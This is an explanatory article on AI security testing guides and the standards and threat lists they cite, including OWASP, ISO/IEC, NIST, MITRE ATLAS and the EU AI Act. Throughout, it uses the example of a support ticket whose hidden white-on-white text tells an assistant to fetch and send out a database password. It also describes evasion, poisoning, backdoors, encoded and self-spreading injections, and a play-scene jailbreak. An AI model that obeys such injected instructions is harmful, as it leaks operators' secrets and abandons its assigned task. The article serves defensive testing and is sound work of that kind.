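# The standards and research papers behind AI security testing guides

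## What AI security testing guides are and what they rest on

AI security testing means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether it withstands the attack. A testing guide sets out which attacks to try and how. Using one is usually voluntary. A company may pick a guide to plan its tests, or a supplier may name one in a test report to reassure a customer. The guides mostly collect what standards bodies, government institutes, academics and tool makers have already published, so a guide's reliability depends on those sources and how carefully its writers read them.

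OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security, runs the AI Testing Guide and the AI Exchange. The Guide is a catalogue of tests, and the Exchange is a broader collection of threats to AI systems and the controls against them. Rob van der Veer founded the Exchange in 2022, and according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview* he also works on ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security.

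### What it adds to other testing

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, divides testing into three strategies. Conventional security testing, or penetration testing, looks for weaknesses that any software can have, such as an exposed password or a server that accepts commands from unauthorized users. Model performance validation runs the model on inputs with known correct answers and checks that it still meets its acceptance criteria. AI security testing simulates attacks on the model.

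Suppose an AI assistant reads customers' support tickets and drafts replies for staff. A penetration tester tries to log in as an administrator and fails. A validation team runs a few hundred old tickets through the assistant and finds the replies as good as before. Then a customer files a ticket with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to fetch the main database password and include it in the reply. If the assistant follows the instruction, the password leaves the company, even though nobody broke in and the assistant's accuracy on ordinary tickets hasn't changed.

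OWASP uses this ticket as a sample test and pairs it with a detection rule that checks whether the assistant called the tool that retrieves passwords and whether any later action sent data outside. The tester collects known attacks, adapts them to the system, and sends them by the same route as real input so that they pass through the production filters. The tester then varies the attacks with synonyms, odd encodings and changed formatting to see whether the filters catch only the original wording. Because the same model can answer the same input differently, the tester also repeats the runs and counts how often each attack succeeds.

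The three strategies overlap, and an AI security test that consists only of prompts will probably miss some faults. Suppose the assistant also searches company documents before it answers. If the search returns a confidential file for a user who has no right to see it, OWASP counts the test as failed even when the model declines to use the file, because the data has already left its protected area. A penetration tester can find that fault by querying the search index directly, without writing a prompt. OWASP also advises testers to check the assistant's tools by sending forged requests straight to the access controls, because an attacker who can change what the model does can get around a rule that exists only in the model's instructions.

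### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines most of the attacks that testing guides name.

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a model gives a wrong result. For example, small changes to a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. An attacker can do this without a copy of the model. OWASP describes a tester attacking a private model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester finds a database of horse photographs with ages, trains a substitute model on it, searches for altered images that fool the substitute, and tries those on the real system. Some also fool the real system, which fails the test because one of them would cause unacceptable harm.

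*Poisoning* means tampering with training data or with the model so that it later misbehaves. For example, a spammer can send messages crafted to mistrain a mail filter that keeps learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace research on poisoned spam filters back to 2008. Poisoning does not fit neatly into the three-way division. OWASP assigns its detection to performance validation, which is reasonable when the poisoning damages the model's general behaviour, but a backdoor is harder to detect this way. The attacker trains the model to misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a small square of white pixels in an image. The model performs normally on everything else, so a validation set without white squares will not reveal the backdoor.

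Other attackers want information. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular illness, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis. *Model extraction* means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. A rival of a paid car-valuation service could submit details of thousands of cars, record the prices and train an imitation on them. OWASP points out that a copy also helps with other attacks, because the attacker can practise evasion on it in private.

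*Prompt injection*, which is particular to language models, uses instructions to make the model act against its operator's or user's intent. It works because an application puts the operator's trusted instructions and untrusted input into one prompt. A customer who talks a car dealer's chatbot into quoting an absurd price is using direct prompt injection. The injection is *indirect* when the instructions arrive through a document, a web page or a tool result, as with the white-on-white ticket. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or change of settings that gets a model to comply with a request its makers want it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused a recipe for napalm gets it by asking for a scene in a play.

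*Red teaming* is a broader term than any of these. It covers testing in which people or programs act as attackers and look for failures, with or without a fixed script. The failures don't have to involve security. OWASP treats AI security testing as one part of red teaming.

### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

Marco Morana and Matteo Meucci wrote the first draft of the AI Testing Guide between April and June 2025. OWASP then invited outside contributions and published version 1 on 26 November 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Earlier guides include NIST's SP 800-115, published in 2008, which covers security testing of networks and computer systems, and OWASP's long-running Web Security Testing Guide and its mobile counterpart. According to the new project's contents page, reposted in AI4SI's *OWASP AI Testing Guide Table of Contents*, AI systems need a separate guide because they have their own risks.

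OWASP sorts the 32 tests by the layer of the system that they examine.

| Layer | Tests | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; sensitive data leaks; input leakage; unsafe outputs; limits on agent behaviour; prompt disclosure; embedding manipulation; model extraction; content bias; hallucinations; toxic output; over-reliance on AI; explainability and interpretability |
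| Model | 7 | Evasion; runtime model poisoning; poisoned training sets; membership inference; inversion attacks; robustness to new data; goal alignment |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply chain tampering; resource exhaustion; plugin boundary violations; capability misuse; fine-tuning poisoning; theft of the model during development |
| Data | 5 | Training data exposure; runtime exfiltration; dataset diversity and coverage; harmful content in data; data minimization and consent |

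According to *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, a summary of the guide on the security blog Hacker Noob Tips, every test follows the same four steps: define an objective, run the test, interpret the response, and recommend a remedy. The guide does not prescribe particular tools.

Going by their titles, roughly ten of the 32 tests involve no attacker and cover concerns such as hallucination, bias, explainability and consent. This is deliberate, because OWASP presents the guide as a standard for "trustworthiness testing", in which security is one concern among several. But the breadth can mislead anyone judging a test report, since a supplier could say that it "tested against the OWASP AI Testing Guide" after checking only dataset coverage and toxic output. Readers can check the claim if the report lists the identifiers of the tests, such as AITG-MOD-04 for membership inference.

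### The kinds of source, and what each can answer

AI security testing guides cite about six kinds of source. No single kind covers all four things a reader may want to know: what is required, what can go wrong, how to test for it, and how often it happens.

Formal standards, such as those of ISO, set requirements for organisations that have agreed to comply, but they need not contain evidence that meeting those requirements keeps attackers out. Government reports, such as the one from NIST, and threat lists, such as OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, describe what can happen. An attack's presence in either shows that competent people thought it worth describing, but not that it is common.

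Many of those entries rest on academic papers, which show that a particular attack worked on particular models under stated conditions. A good paper also shows how to test, because other people can repeat its method. A guide draws on only a small sample of this research. Vassilev and colleagues put the number of works about attacks of this kind on the preprint server arXiv at more than 11,000 between 2021 and July 2024, and they say they do not try to survey them all.

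Benchmarks and tools are about how to test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. One example is AdvBench, which OWASP lists among its references for prompt injection. A tool is software that carries out attacks. OWASP warns that tools for evasion testing often contain curated versions of published attacks, so passing them is little evidence that a system can resist unpublished ones. OWASP also rates tools on popularity, community support, scalability and ease of integration, none of which measures how well a tool finds weaknesses. Its list of the threats each tool covers is more useful. It lists Foolbox, for instance, only for evasion, so a guide would be wrong to cite Foolbox in support of a poisoning test.

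Incident records are the only kind of source that provides much evidence of how often attacks happen outside the laboratory, and they include only the attacks that somebody noticed and chose to report.

Reference lists tend to mix different kinds of sources. OWASP's *AI Security References* lists an ISO standard on big data security a few lines away from the MIT AI Risk Repository and two "Awesome" lists, which are collections of links. A newcomer can't tell from the layout that these have different standing.

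### Normative and informative references

Standards writers formally distinguish between normative and informative references. A *normative reference* is a document that a user must follow to comply with the standard that cites it. An *informative reference* only offers background or support. The usual wording calls normative references "indispensable for the application of this document". Electric Book Works' *Normative references* reproduces this wording from a template of the engineering body IEEE. Under the same passage, only the cited edition applies if a reference is dated; otherwise the latest edition applies, including any amendments. A new edition or amendment of an undated reference can therefore change what a standard requires, even if the standard itself isn't revised.

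Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that "guide" and "guidance" in their report mean informative references for voluntary use, and that the report establishes no legal requirement. A testing guide that cites the report can use its definitions but gains no authority from it to impose requirements. Obligations can still come from elsewhere. For example, if a customer writes the OWASP guide into a contract, the guide binds that supplier, and whether it is a standard then matters little between the two.

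### Three questions to put to a citation

Checking a citation means asking what claim the source is cited for, whether the source supports that claim, and whether the claim still holds. The announcement of the AI Testing Guide is good practice for this because it is short and its citations look beyond question.

In it, OWASP cites the NIST report and the Top 10 for LLM Applications as evidence that AI systems fail for reasons that go far beyond security. It then lists nine kinds of failure, including prompt injection, poisoning, bias, hallucination and the slow degradation of models. Citing the two sources to show what can happen is a fair use of a threat list.

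The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues covers manipulation, leaks and poisoning, but it expressly excludes failures that occur without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. It is therefore no evidence that models degrade over time or make things up unprompted. That claim is very likely true, but the Top 10 is the only source cited that supports it. Citations also become less accurate as other people repeat them. Hacker Noob Tips lists the guide as aligned with both "NIST AI 100-2e standards" and the "NIST Adversarial Machine Learning Taxonomy", but these are two names for the same report, which is not a standard.

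Whether a source still holds depends partly on its findings and its edition. Vassilev and colleagues caution that people adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice, without any proof of security, so a paper's finding that a defence held can become outdated when someone publishes a better attack. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a separate list of requirements for checking AI systems, numbers each requirement, and a number cited without a version refers to the latest text. OWASP acknowledges that this becomes a problem as the standard changes and asks writers to include the version. An old test report that omits it may now point to a requirement that the testers never checked.

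## Establishing what a cited standard requires

Testing guides cite standards by number, but readers can't tell from the number alone whether the document contains obligations or advice, or whether it has been published yet. An AISVS number without a version is similarly incomplete. The issuer's catalogue page and free sample usually provide the missing information. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, jointly publish most of the standards discussed here. A copy of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) costs 159 Swiss francs for 34 pages, but the free sample includes the scope and the list of normative references, which show most of what a citation can support.

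ISO and IEC standards are voluntary and, like the OWASP guide, bind a company only through a contract or a law.

### Status and type

ISO tracks each document with a stage code. Code 20.00 means that a committee has registered a new project, 50.00 that the final text has gone forward for approval, 60.60 that ISO has published it, and 90.60 that a periodic review has closed. An International Standard or a Technical Specification can contain requirements, while a Technical Report only provides information. ISO documents use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation.

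Catalogue pages can mislead readers about a document's type and whether it is final. ISO's page for the specification on testing AI gives its stage as "International Standard published", a label ISO uses for code 60.60 whatever the type of document. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026) is a draft for public comment, but BSI, the British standards body, lists it as a "Current" standard published on 2 February 2026. The only signs that it is a draft are the letters DC in its number and a line that equates it with an ISO draft.

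A published standard can refer to other standards that are not yet published. The introduction to ISO/IEC's 2025 specification describes other parts of the same series, numbered 42119, in the present tense. It says that part 7 "provides technology-agnostic guidance for conducting red teaming assessments" and that part 8 covers text systems built on generative AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* entered the work programme only on 15 April 2025, and the German standards institute, DIN, still listed it as a project in August 2026, under the title *Artificial intelligence*. A guide writer who had read only the introduction could reasonably cite part 7 without realising that it was unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is at the same early stage, according to its catalogue entry, and its working group's draft builds on part 7. ISO/IEC's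 *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, on verification and validation, is further along, and its second draft went forward for formal approval on 6 February 2026.

### Management standards, lists of controls and test methods

Standards that mention testing serve quite different purposes. We can illustrate this with the support assistant from the previous section, which reads customers' tickets and might follow an instruction hidden in one.

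A management standard covers how the company organises itself. The company must decide who is responsible for the assistant, assess its risks, choose how to check it, and keep records. A list of controls sets more specific requirements for the system. For example, the assistant's credentials must expire, or its access to the password store must depend on the user's rights. A test method sets out the steps a tester follows, such as filing a ticket with a hidden instruction, repeating this twenty times, and recording a failure if the assistant fetches the password even once.

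A company can satisfy a management standard without anyone having requested a specific security test. People who cite such a standard as though it were a test method skip the step of choosing the tests, and that choice largely determines how useful the results are.

#### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is the management standard that buyers of AI systems are most likely to encounter. The easiest place to read its full text is the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which is identical to the ISO edition.

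Control A.6.2.4 in Annex A covers testing. It requires the organisation to "define and document verification and validation measures" for its AI system and specify criteria for their use. The guidance in Annex B suggests these might include testing methods and tools, a choice of test data that represents the intended use, acceptable error rates, and release criteria, but it doesn't prescribe a method or give a number. Annex B's guidance on design documents lists data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as threats specific to AI, but doesn't include prompt injection.

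Although ISO labels both annexes "normative", not everything in them is compulsory. The opening of Annex A says that organisations need not use all the controls and can design their own. Annex B repeats each control with "should" in place of "shall", and lets organisations modify or replace the guidance. A company could therefore conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without adopting A.6.2.4, if it had dealt with the relevant risks in some other way.

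The stronger duty to test is in the main text, where the company has no such choice. Clause 8.3 requires the company to carry out its risk treatment plan, verify that the plan is effective, and keep records of the results. If the company's risk assessment lists prompt injection as a risk to be treated, the company has to check somehow that the treatment works. Clause 8.3 creates no duty to test for prompt injection if the assessment overlooks it. A reader who wants to know what a company tested under ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore ask for the risk assessment first.

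Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to determine what to measure, by which methods and when, so that the results are valid. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits by objective and impartial auditors, who check the management system against the standard and the organisation's own rules. These auditors examine how the organisation manages AI and are not required to attack a model.

#### What AISVS requires

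OWASP's AISVS is a list of controls. OWASP says it is "not a governance framework" and leaves governance to ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in twelve chapters, including one on adversarial robustness. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, and OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. A supplier who claims to "meet AISVS" without naming a level may have met only Level 1.

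OWASP wants each requirement to be testable, and judging a claim is mostly a matter of working out what kind of test would satisfy the requirement. Its own example is requirement C9.4.3: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." This check is worthwhile, but an auditor can do it by reading a configuration file and a log, without attacking the system. The requirement has a pass criterion, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, but the company sets the schedule, so rotating credentials once every ten years would satisfy the wording.

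A tester has to go to OWASP's Research Wiki for the procedure. For every requirement, the wiki gives audit steps, tools and the evidence to collect, along with notes on immature tools and open research questions. OWASP locks the text of each published release of the standard, but the wiki is separate and can change, so a report that relies on it should give the date the testers read it.

### The standards on how to test

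The ISO documents closest to test methods began as an extension of ordinary software testing. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), usually cited as TR 29119-11, is a Technical Report, so it can't contain requirements. ISO still publishes it free of charge, and its periodic review has closed. It predates ChatGPT, so a guide should not cite it for attacks on chatbots.

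The ISO/IEC report mainly covers the test oracle problem. An oracle is the source a tester uses to determine the correct output. For a payroll program, the tester can calculate the correct salary and compare. For an AI system, there may be no agreed correct output, or the output may change from run to run, so the tester can't say whether the test has passed. The report's suggested techniques include back-to-back testing, in which the tester compares two versions of a system on the same inputs, and metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect. For example, the tester can ask a support assistant the same question in two wordings and record a failure if the replies contradict each other, without needing to know the ideal reply. The report also includes some measures of how much of a neural network a test has exercised, and a short clause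 on adversarial examples.

This problem affects security tests less than quality tests. If the attack hidden in the ticket works, the password has left the company, and testers don't have to debate the correct output. They still have to decide how many successful attacks in repeated runs are too many, and a general testing standard is unlikely to set that limit for a particular business.

TS 42119-2 (2025) can contain requirements because it is a Technical Specification. It explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, the general standards for software testing, to AI. The tester uses the system's risks to choose types of test, including specialist ones for data quality and for models, and then techniques for designing the test cases. Following it should produce a reasoned plan and decent records, but two competent teams could still run different attacks because they judged the risks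 differently.

The 24029 series is narrower and covers the robustness of neural networks, which matters mainly for evasion. Part 1 is a Technical Report that surveys ways to assess robustness, and the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions it only in a note, as further information. Part 2 covers formal methods, which analysts use to try to prove that no input change within a stated limit alters the network's answer. Part 3, which BSI lists as a current draft, covers statistical methods, which estimate from samples how often the answer changes. Both kinds of method require someone to choose the limit, and a proof about small changes to an image does not apply to a rewritten sentence in a support ticket.

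ETSI TR 104 066, a technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, surveys methods for security testing of AI. Like ISO's reports, it sets no requirements.

### Security guidance that isn't a test

The Serbian standards institute's record gives 14 October 2026 as the publication date of ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). Any guide that cited the standard before then, including any written alongside version 1 of the OWASP AI Testing Guide in 2025, was citing a draft and needs checking against the final text.

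ISO/IEC 27090 is a full International Standard, but the word "requirements" does not appear in its scope. Its aim is to "provide information to organizations" about the consequences of AI-specific threats and to describe how to detect and mitigate them. A guide can cite the standard to show that a threat deserves attention, but a report that claims "compliance with ISO/IEC 27090" needs to explain what compliance means.

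NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, January 2023) is voluntary too. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations evaluate and document a system's security, but they choose the tests. OWASP presents AISVS as a source of the testable controls that such a framework does not specify.

ETSI EN 304 223 sets a security baseline for AI models and systems. It requires developers to test the security of their systems before release, but they need to get a testing method from another source.

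### Checking a list of normative references

ISO counts a reference as normative when some or all of the cited document's content "constitutes requirements of this document", so a standard's list of normative references is a quick way to check what it requires. ISO/IEC 42001 lists only ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which supplies concepts and terminology, so a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following a testing standard. TS 42119-2 lists two parts of the 29119 series, one on test processes and one on test documentation. Both references are undated, so the latest editions apply.

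The World Digital Technology Academy's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024), numbered AI-STR-01, is a test standard for applications built on language models. The Academy, a non-governmental organisation, designates the document as its own norm. The standard's subject is closer to a tester's needs than anything from ISO so far, with sections on retrieval from company documents, agents with too much freedom to act, poisoned training data and backdoors. The Academy leaves tests of the underlying models for a later document. It acknowledges that some suppliers' components can't be tested, and recommends outside auditors for those.

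Its normative references, which the Academy calls "essential for applying and understanding this document", are a mixture. They include:

- the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on generative AI;
- President Biden's executive order on AI, by way of a White House fact sheet;
- a textbook, and a blog post from the Cloud Security Alliance;
- the 2023 edition of NIST's report on adversarial machine learning;
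- OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications and its AI Exchange;
- the Confidential Computing Consortium, which is an organisation.

Nobody can satisfy the whole reference list in AI-STR-01. One entry is a consortium, which a tester cannot comply with. President Trump revoked the listed executive order in January 2025, NIST replaced the listed 2023 report two months later, and the OWASP entries name no edition. The Academy probably meant the list as a bibliography. The tests themselves may be good, but a report that claims conformity with AI-STR-01 should identify the test clauses it followed.

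### How the EU AI Act depends on standards

A voluntary standard can acquire legal weight through Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The article requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For security, it requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It contains no test procedure or threshold, and providers have considerable room to argue about what "appropriate" means.

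Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard and, once it is finished, can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider who meets the standard is presumed to meet the parts of the Act it covers. A provider may choose another route, but must then show compliance without that presumption.

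The standard intended for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, prEN 18282, is still a draft, as the "pr" indicates. On its home page, OWASP's *AI Exchange* project claims to have shaped both this draft and ISO/IEC 27090, so a guide that cites all three has fewer independent sources than it seems to.

A standard can be European without being harmonised. On 13 March 2026, CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), as a European standard without changes. The European foreword lists the countries "bound to implement" it, but the obligation falls on their national standards bodies, which had until September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw conflicting standards. No company has to follow the standard as a result, and the foreword gives it no role under the AI Act. ETSI's EN 304 223 is also a European standard, and that status does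 not create a presumption of conformity either.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

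The postponement gives the standards bodies time to finish and leaves the wording of Article 15 mostly unchanged. In December 2026, "compliant with Article 15" in a test report describes preparation for a future duty, measured against a standard that may still change. A customer can make the duty apply sooner by putting it in a contract. For many systems the date makes no difference. An ordinary support chatbot, for example, usually isn't high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it.

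### Where each document stands

The table gives the latest recorded status. "Voluntary" means that the document binds nobody without a contract or a law.

| Document | Issuer | Status | Binding or voluntary | Test procedure? | Pass criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC | Published December 2023; European standard since March 2026 | Voluntary | No; the organisation chooses | No; the organisation sets its own |
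| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC | Published 14 October 2026 | Voluntary; information and advice | No; describes detection and mitigation | No |
| TR 29119-11 | ISO/IEC | Published November 2020; review closed | Voluntary; informative only | General techniques | No; explains why one is hard to set |
| TS 42119-2 | ISO/IEC | Published November 2025 | Voluntary; contains requirements | General process and choice of techniques | No common threshold |
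| TS 42119-3 | ISO/IEC | Second draft up for approval, February 2026 | None until published | Draft guidance on verification and validation | Not final |
| TS 42119-7 and 42119-8 | ISO/IEC | In development, mid-2026 | None until published | Planned, including red teaming | Not final |
| 24029 series | ISO/IEC | Parts 1 and 2 published; part 3 a draft, February 2026 | Voluntary | Methods for assessing robustness | No common threshold |
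| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Published | Voluntary | No; expects testing | No common threshold |
| TR 104 066 | ETSI | Published | Voluntary; informative only | General methods | No |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Draft | Voluntary; legal weight only if harmonised | Not final | Not final |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | Published January 2023 | Voluntary | No | No |
| AISVS 1.0 | OWASP | Latest stable version | Voluntary | Audit steps in a separate wiki | Yes, for each requirement; some values left to the organisation |

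### "Tested in line with ISO/IEC 42001"

Suppose a supplier of the support assistant sends a prospective customer a report that says "The chatbot was tested in line with ISO/IEC 42001."

Control A.6.2.4 requires a supplier only to define and document its measures and specify criteria, so a supplier can meet it without testing its assistant's security. For example, a supplier would meet it by running 300 old tickets through the assistant, requiring staff to accept 95 per cent of the replies, and recording a score of 97. A supplier that does test security would also meet it, for example by filing 50 tickets with hidden instructions, repeating each one twenty times, and requiring that the assistant never fetch a password.

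The sentence may not establish that the company conforms to the standard. "In line with" is weaker than "certified to", and even a certificate would cover a management system, not a chatbot. The organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a certificate for the research department might be irrelevant to a product the support division built.

The claim does have some value, because a company that really follows ISO/IEC 42001 must keep records that a customer can ask to see. The most useful are these:

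1. The certificate, if there is one, with its scope. It should include the team that builds and runs the assistant.
2. The statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it has adopted and justifies those it has left out. It shows whether A.6.2.4 is among them.
3. The risk assessment. If prompt injection isn't in it, the standard gave the company no reason to test for it.
4. The documented measures and criteria, with the date on which the company set them. Criteria written after the results deserve little trust.
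5. The results, including failures and what the company did about them. Clause 10.2 requires a record of corrective action when something does not conform.

A supplier who can produce these does not need the original sentence. The report could state that testers filed 50 tickets with hidden instructions through the production system, ran each one 20 times, and saw the assistant fetch the password in three of the 1,000 runs, against a limit of zero. It could add that the company chose this test because its risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 had rated indirect prompt injection as a serious risk. The customer can then see why the company ran the test and that the assistant failed it.

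## Matching the threat lists to one another

The supplier in the last example tested for indirect prompt injection because its own risk assessment used that name. If a customer's risk register follows a different list, somebody has to decide which entry in the register the test result belongs to.

Testers draw their test cases mainly from five lists: NIST's report on adversarial machine learning, MITRE's ATLAS, the matrix in the OWASP AI Exchange, and two OWASP Top 10s, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. (An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.) The lists cover many of the same attacks but divide them up differently.

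### NIST's classes and numbers

Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI systems by type. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces content such as text or images. Each type has its own taxonomy, which groups attacks by the attacker's goal. Availability attacks stop other people from using the system. Integrity attacks make the system produce the output the attacker wants. Privacy attacks extract restricted information, which can include the model's parameters as well as personal data. The taxonomy for generative AI adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's limits on the output, as a jailbreak does.

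The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, such as publishing a pre-trained model with a backdoor in it. This is a route into the system, and the attacker could have any of the goals above. NIST's index therefore already sorts attacks in two ways, by goal and by route.

The taxonomy also classifies attacks by when they happen (training or deployment), what the attacker controls, and what the attacker knows. An attacker on a generative system might control some of the training data, the model itself, the queries, or the documents and web pages the model reads while it runs. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and grey-box attackers fall in between. A tester needs these details as much as the class name. Membership inference is numbered NISTAML.033 whether the tester has the model's parameters or can only send it fifty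 queries, but a model that withstands the fifty queries could still fail against someone with the parameters.

Each heading in the index has a two-digit number and each attack a three-digit one, so NISTAML.03 is privacy and NISTAML.033 falls under it. In the generative half of the index, 13 distinct attacks take up 20 lines because several appear under more than one heading. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 under availability, integrity and privacy, even though 01 is the number for availability. A spreadsheet that groups findings by their first two digits would therefore list a password stolen through this attack under availability. Model poisoning, by contrast, has three different numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain.

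### What the other lists sort by

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary networks. ATLAS sorts its entries by the steps of an attack. A *tactic* is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as gaining access, stealing credentials or getting data out. A *technique* is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a number, such as AML.T0020 for poisoning training data, and a whole attack is a chain of techniques. In the example of the support assistant and its white-on-white ticket, one entry describes the injected instruction, and others describe taking the password and sending it out.

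ATLAS suits a defender who wants to know at which step to stop an attack. The MITRE framework SAFE-AI (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), for example, combines ATLAS with NIST standards to help organisations select and assess security controls.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists different kinds of risks. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design weakness in which the application has more tools or permissions than it needs, and sensitive information disclosure is a result. The ticket attack involves all three, so a tester who files a finding under each has reported one incident three times.

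The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP published in December 2025, applies the same approach to agents. Its entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. OWASP's AI Exchange, however, treats goal hijacking as an impact of prompt injection and related attacks, and doesn't list it as a separate threat.

The Exchange's matrix has 18 rows. Each lists an asset and the harm to it, such as the confidentiality of training data, then the part of the system where the attacker gets in, and then the name of the threat. Poisoning takes up four rows because an attacker can tamper with the running model, with the model during development, with the training data, or with a model from a supplier.

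The ticket that steals a password shows how far apart the lists can be.

| List | Sorts mainly by | Where the ticket goes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Type of system, then attacker's goal | Generative AI, privacy |
| MITRE ATLAS | Step in the attack | Prompt injection, followed by techniques for taking the password and sending it out |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) | Type of risk | Prompt injection, and arguably two other entries |
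| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Type of risk in agents | Goal hijacking, and arguably tool misuse |
| AI Exchange matrix | Asset and harm, then part of the system | Integrity of model behaviour, through use of the model |

The ticket is a privacy attack on NIST's list because the attacker wanted a secret, but an integrity attack in the Exchange because the model did something its operator didn't want. Both classifications are reasonable, and careful rewording won't make them equivalent. Categories match one-to-one only where two lists happen to draw a boundary in the same place. Elsewhere, whoever is matching the lists has to go back to what the attacker did and classify it again.

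### Indirect prompt injection from list to list

Vassilev and colleagues call an injection indirect when it comes from a third party who controls something the model reads, and direct when it comes from the system's main user. The classification therefore depends on the product. An injection in a customer's ticket is an indirect attack on an assistant that drafts replies for staff. If the company let customers chat with the assistant, the same words typed into the chat would be a direct attack.

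They connect indirect injection with "at least three categories of attacker goals". We can write a ticket for each:

- A ticket tells the assistant to carry out a long, repetitive task before it answers anything, and the queue of replies stalls. This is an attack on availability.
- A ticket makes the assistant draft a reply that promises a refund the company doesn't offer. This is an attack on integrity.
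- A ticket makes the assistant fetch the database password and send it out. This is an attack on privacy, and NIST has a more specific number for it as well, NISTAML.039, for compromising connected resources.

Even within one list, the numbered identifiers leave out some detail. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that arrive in two stages, the first of which sends the model to another page for the rest. They also describe injections encoded in Base64, which the model decodes itself, and an email that instructs the model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. None of these has its own identifier, so a tester who works only from the index could miss them.

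#### To ATLAS

The ATLAS technique is AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, and its sub-technique AML.T0051.001 covers the indirect form. All three tickets map to AML.T0051.001. That number doesn't identify the attacker's goal, which ATLAS records in later steps of the chain. A reader who sees only the number can't tell whether the company risks a stalled queue, a false promise or a stolen password.

Ready-made mappings can lose more detail. AI Defense Matrix's *Framework Alignment*, which assigns ATLAS techniques to types of asset, lists AML.T0051 without the sub-technique, so it also loses the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection. It labels AML.T0056 "Embedding Inversion Attack", which looks like a mistake, because MITRE has used that number for extracting a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). It is worth taking a minute to look up each number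 in ATLAS before copying it.

#### To the OWASP Top 10

The matching entry is LLM01:2025, Prompt Injection, which covers direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks. The label doesn't show the attacker's position, so one tester could type hostile prompts into the assistant, another could file tickets with hidden instructions, and both could report that they tested for LLM01. If only staff can type to the assistant, the company has much more reason to worry about the tickets.

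Going back the other way is also risky. The tickets belong under NISTAML.015, but a reader who looks up "Prompt Injection" in NIST's index will find an entry with that name, NISTAML.018, and may take it as the match for LLM01. In the body of the report, NISTAML.018 is the number for direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the main user.

A second OWASP entry, goal hijacking, also applies to agents. It fits the password ticket well, since the assistant abandons its task for the attacker's, but it fits the ticket with the false refund less well, because the assistant is still drafting a reply, even though the reply is bad.

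#### To the test

The OWASP AI Testing Guide has separate tests for direct prompt injection (AITG-APP-01) and indirect prompt injection (AITG-APP-02). A reader who starts from NISTAML.015 or the ATLAS sub-technique for indirect injection can go straight to AITG-APP-02. LLM01:2025 covers both forms, so a reader who starts there should run both tests.

AITG-APP-02 still doesn't specify the attacker's goal. It covers all three tickets, so a supplier that tried only the password ticket can truthfully report a pass. A customer whose risk register follows NIST's index might then tick off NISTAML.015 under availability, integrity and privacy, although the supplier tested only one of them.

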